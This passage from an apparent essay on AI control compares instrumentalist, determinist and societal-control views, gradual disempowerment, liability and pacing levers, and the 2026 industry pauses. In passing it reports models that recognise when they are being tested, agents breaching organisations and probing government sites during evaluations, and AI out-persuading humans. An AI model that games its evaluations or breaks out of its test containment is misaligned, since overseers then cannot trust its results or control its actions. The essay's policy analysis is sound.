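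However, Liu also says that global competition guarantees that generative AI will keep developing, so ethicists should guide it rather than restrict it. He rules out the largest sacrifice people could make for control. His theory works better for a person with a smartphone, who can decide alone to put it down, than for a country, which has to consider what its rivals will do if it slows its AI research.

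In July 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping. Wen rejects the idea that algorithms should dominate business, society and the design of institutions, and cites Marx's view of machines as extensions of human powers. Wen warns of an AI system that distributes information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. To prevent this, Wen proposes laws on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, along with ethics reviews from research through to use, accountability for companies, and public education.

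The title describes a goal, not present systems. Wen also wants AI to be traceable and explainable. A law can require this, but engineers have to work out how to do it. The commentary aims its accountability measures at companies, although citizens may find it just as hard to question a ministry that allocates housing by algorithm.

### Why agents need technical limits

Milder arguments for societal control leave room for technical safeguards. The Internet Governance Project, in a reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, takes a purer instrumentalist position. It argues that machines have no values and that only living things can have purposes of their own, so a computer could never escape human control without becoming alive. It concludes that people should look for the humans behind the machine, and for the laws and incentives that reward them.

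This is good advice about responsibility, but the argument about life doesn't settle whether a system is dangerous. The same essay describes a guided missile, which steers towards whatever target its user chose. If the user chose badly, the missile is dangerous without being alive. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who called AI a creature, likewise says he fears complex behaviour that the makers of AI systems can't fully explain or predict, whether or not the systems are sentient.

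Narayanan and Kapoor give a better answer, using the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work. In their view, organisations require every system to do well on small tasks first. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements removed the uncertainty.

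Research since then has made it seem less likely that the risk is zero, though none of the harm has been catastrophic. Some models can recognise tests, so their owners learn less from seeing them pass a small task than they would with the robot. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, which may be right, but someone still has to solve it. They also expected the risks of AI to come mainly from its use rather than its development. However, the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. Email filters and product liability come too late to prevent harm that happens before a product exists.

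Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better containment would have prevented these breaches. They recommend giving a system access only to what its task requires, adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a threshold, and making its actions reversible. This is a good reply, but these measures are all technical limits on the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't show that institutions could manage agents without system-level control. Their main disagreement with many safety researchers is about whether to rely on training a model to behave well.

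*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, also objects that they infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it.

They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This result doesn't contradict the prediction, since people often give to charity willingly. But the prediction now looks less reassuring, because it covers only requests that people recognise as being against their interests.

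The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that system-level control can ever be complete. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes limiting what a system can do from designing what it wants, and argues that neither can guarantee safety for a superintelligence that improves itself. He also shows that "control" has several meanings. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop:

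- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the next safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and might drive to a gym because the exercise would do the passenger good.

The passenger has less say at each step, even though the car may serve her better. Engineers can build any of these cars, but they have no special authority to decide how much say she should have.

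Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, so his argument has little bearing on today's agents. Guaranteed safety is also a very high standard, which even aircraft don't meet. He answers that partial safety isn't enough if a failure could end humanity. Anyone who accepts this has to turn back to societal control, because only laws or agreements could stop people from building such a system.

### When institutions no longer need people

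In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that would remain even if no AI system ever rebelled. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, competition will push decision-makers to use fewer people, and institutions will have less reason to serve people. The conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, stresses that this could happen without AI systems coordinating to seize power.

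BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* gives the example of a state that no longer needs its people's taxes. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages and household spending. A general strike that halved the revenue from those taxes would cost the government $35 billion, so it has to listen. If AI companies came to pay $96 billion of the total, leaving $4 billion from wages and spending, the same strike would cost only $2 billion. People could still vote, but they would have lost one way of making the government respect the result.

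Many governments that depend on oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades, and that strengthening them beforehand matters a great deal.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption needs an argument, because progress depends on electricity, chips and political order, which have to come from the same economies and governments that are supposed to be drifting away from human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality and the concentration of power very seriously but think such risks are unlikely to end humanity.

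Even if the danger falls short of extinction, the argument refutes the idea that obedience is enough. An obedient system serves whoever commands it, and in this scenario most people no longer command anything important. The scenario also creates a problem for societal control, because the institutions that are supposed to control AI would be losing their reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues call for research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and limits on the growth of AI's influence. Societies would have to adopt these measures while governments still needed their people.

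### Is the path already fixed?

Mechanize, an American company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues in its 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* that developers have no real choice between building agents that automate whole jobs and building tools that merely assist workers. It says agents are so useful that somebody will build them. Its evidence includes cases of simultaneous invention, such as the aluminium process that Heilbroner also cited. Mechanize adds that full automation will probably be very good for people.

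Drago (2025) replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others even if they can't stop technology altogether. If a government funds better defences against cyberattacks before it funds more capable AI agents, the defences arrive earlier relative to the agents, which can then do less damage.

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that Mechanize treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Kulveit grants that humanity isn't very coherent now, but thinks it could become better at acting on purpose. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a determinist, largely agrees that production shapes society. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation, which somebody has to fund and control. But it notes that Mechanize argues at length that technology determines social outcomes and devotes only a paragraph and a half to why the outcome will be good. *Human Agency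 at Stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits people's agency.

Simultaneous invention is no better evidence for Mechanize's claim than it was for Heilbroner's. It doesn't show that inventions must arrive at a particular speed, or that everyone must use them in the same way. Mechanize accepts part of this, since it says people can hasten automation or leave it to others. If they can hasten it, they can also slow it. A five-year delay might not change the final technology, but it could give researchers time to make agents more reliable and voters time to decide who should own them.

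Mechanize's best point is that full automation would be extremely valuable. Countries lost little by giving up supersonic airliners or embryo editing, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose a great deal.

### Two test cases

Suppose ten companies fish the same sea in a market without effective rules, and each has an AI system that directs its boats and always does what the company asks. An extra tonne of fish caught today is worth one tonne to the company that catches it but reduces future catches by two tonnes, shared equally among the ten. The company therefore gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 tonnes, while the ten together lose one tonne. Every system correctly advises its owner to catch more. If all ten do so, each company catches one extra tonne today and loses two tonnes of future catches.

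Better training would not help, because the systems already do what they are told. More capable systems would deplete the fish sooner. A catch limit would solve the problem, and once owners had to respect it, systems that follow instructions would make it easy to keep.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) generalises this worry, arguing that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth too. It recommends capping resource use, treating AI as a commons and preferring tools to agents. The inference from the economy's goal to the AI system's goal is loose, since no fishing company needs to tell its software to increase national income. But a cap would still suit the fishing case well, because the companies' separate instructions cause the harm and a cap overrides all of them.

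Good institutions can limit the harm from an unreliable system, but they can't make it reliable. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, it looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Good records and independent researchers can expose a fault like this, and a hospital can then stop using the program, but somebody has to rebuild it before it can detect sepsis reliably.

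An AI agent would give courts and regulators less time to act. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions a day in a hospital and one in 1,000 is harmful. If staff catch 90% of the harmful ones, one still gets through every day. The courts can compensate the patients and the regulator can withdraw the agent's licence only after the harm has happened.

Good institutions can refuse to use an unreliable system, but a reliable system offers no similar safeguard against bad institutions. This gives societal control some priority, but only while refusal remains possible. An agent that breaks out of a test takes the decision away from the hospital, and a competitor that uses the agent anyway can put the hospital at a serious disadvantage if it refuses.

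### Which levers each view supports

People who want to control AI have five main options. They can train systems to behave differently or write design rules, such as a legal requirement that an agent's actions be reversible. Liability makes companies pay for harm, competition policy limits monopolies, and agreed pacing means competitors slow down together. The table shows what each view implies, though people who hold a view don't always accept its implications.

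| | Training | Design rules | Liability | Competition policy | Agreed pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumentalism** | Yes, to follow users' instructions | Few, as for other tools | Yes, as the main lever | Yes, against monopolies | Seldom needed |
| **Determinism** | Helps people adapt | Helps people adapt | Can't change the path | Can't change the path | Futile |
| **Substantivism** | More of the same technical thinking | More of the same technical thinking | Too weak | Too weak | Only if people's values change |
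| **Social shaping** | Yes, with a public say in the values | Yes | Yes | Yes, so that more groups decide | Possible if the main groups agree |
| **Co-evolution** | Yes, with regular revision | Yes, to keep actions reversible | Yes | Yes, to keep alternatives open | Yes, to gain time for learning |
| **Hybrid view** | Yes, because systems have tendencies | Yes, including limits on self-copying | Yes, for makers | Mixed: rivals may select harmful versions | Yes, because testing takes time |

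Liability has the widest appeal among people who think control is possible, but it fails for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million and it may rationally take the risk. Design rules or compulsory insurance would have to make up for this shortfall.

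Competition policy can also conflict with agreements to pace AI development. If rival companies agree to delay their products, a regulator may treat the agreement as a cartel unless the government has approved it. Open models increase competition, but their developers can't withdraw them if a pause becomes necessary.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about whether competitors can agree to slow down. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Dafoe's account of competition would predict this change.

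However, companies slowed some of their work after the Hugging Face attack in July. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the Indian news agency ANI reported that month. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide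 slowdown wasn't necessary, though he mentioned Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

Later in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

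These pauses show that a company in a race can slow down, but they are much weaker evidence that competitors can slow down together. OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused trouble. Further incidents could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation, so pausing was partly in its own interest. Its rivals meanwhile carried on. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

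Governments had not agreed on a limit by early October either. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord set no pace for AI development, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help build trust, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

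Amodei's first step may still matter more than it seems, because an agreement to slow down needs people who can detect cheating. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by secretly breaking the agreement, but if caught would forfeit that gain and lose another $30 billion. Cheating is profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught is below one in four. At one in four, the expected gain (¾ × $10 billion) equals the expected loss (¼ × $30 billion). Evaluators who work inside a company and can see its training runs might raise the chance well above that.

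How long AI companies can pause without losing their lead depends partly on how far apart the competitors are. If Chinese models still trailed American ones by at least four months, as Epoch AI estimated, the American companies could have paused together for three months and stayed ahead, provided nobody stole their models in the meantime. A year-long pause would have required China's agreement. The leading companies within the United States are much closer together, so one that pauses alone for even a few weeks may fall behind.
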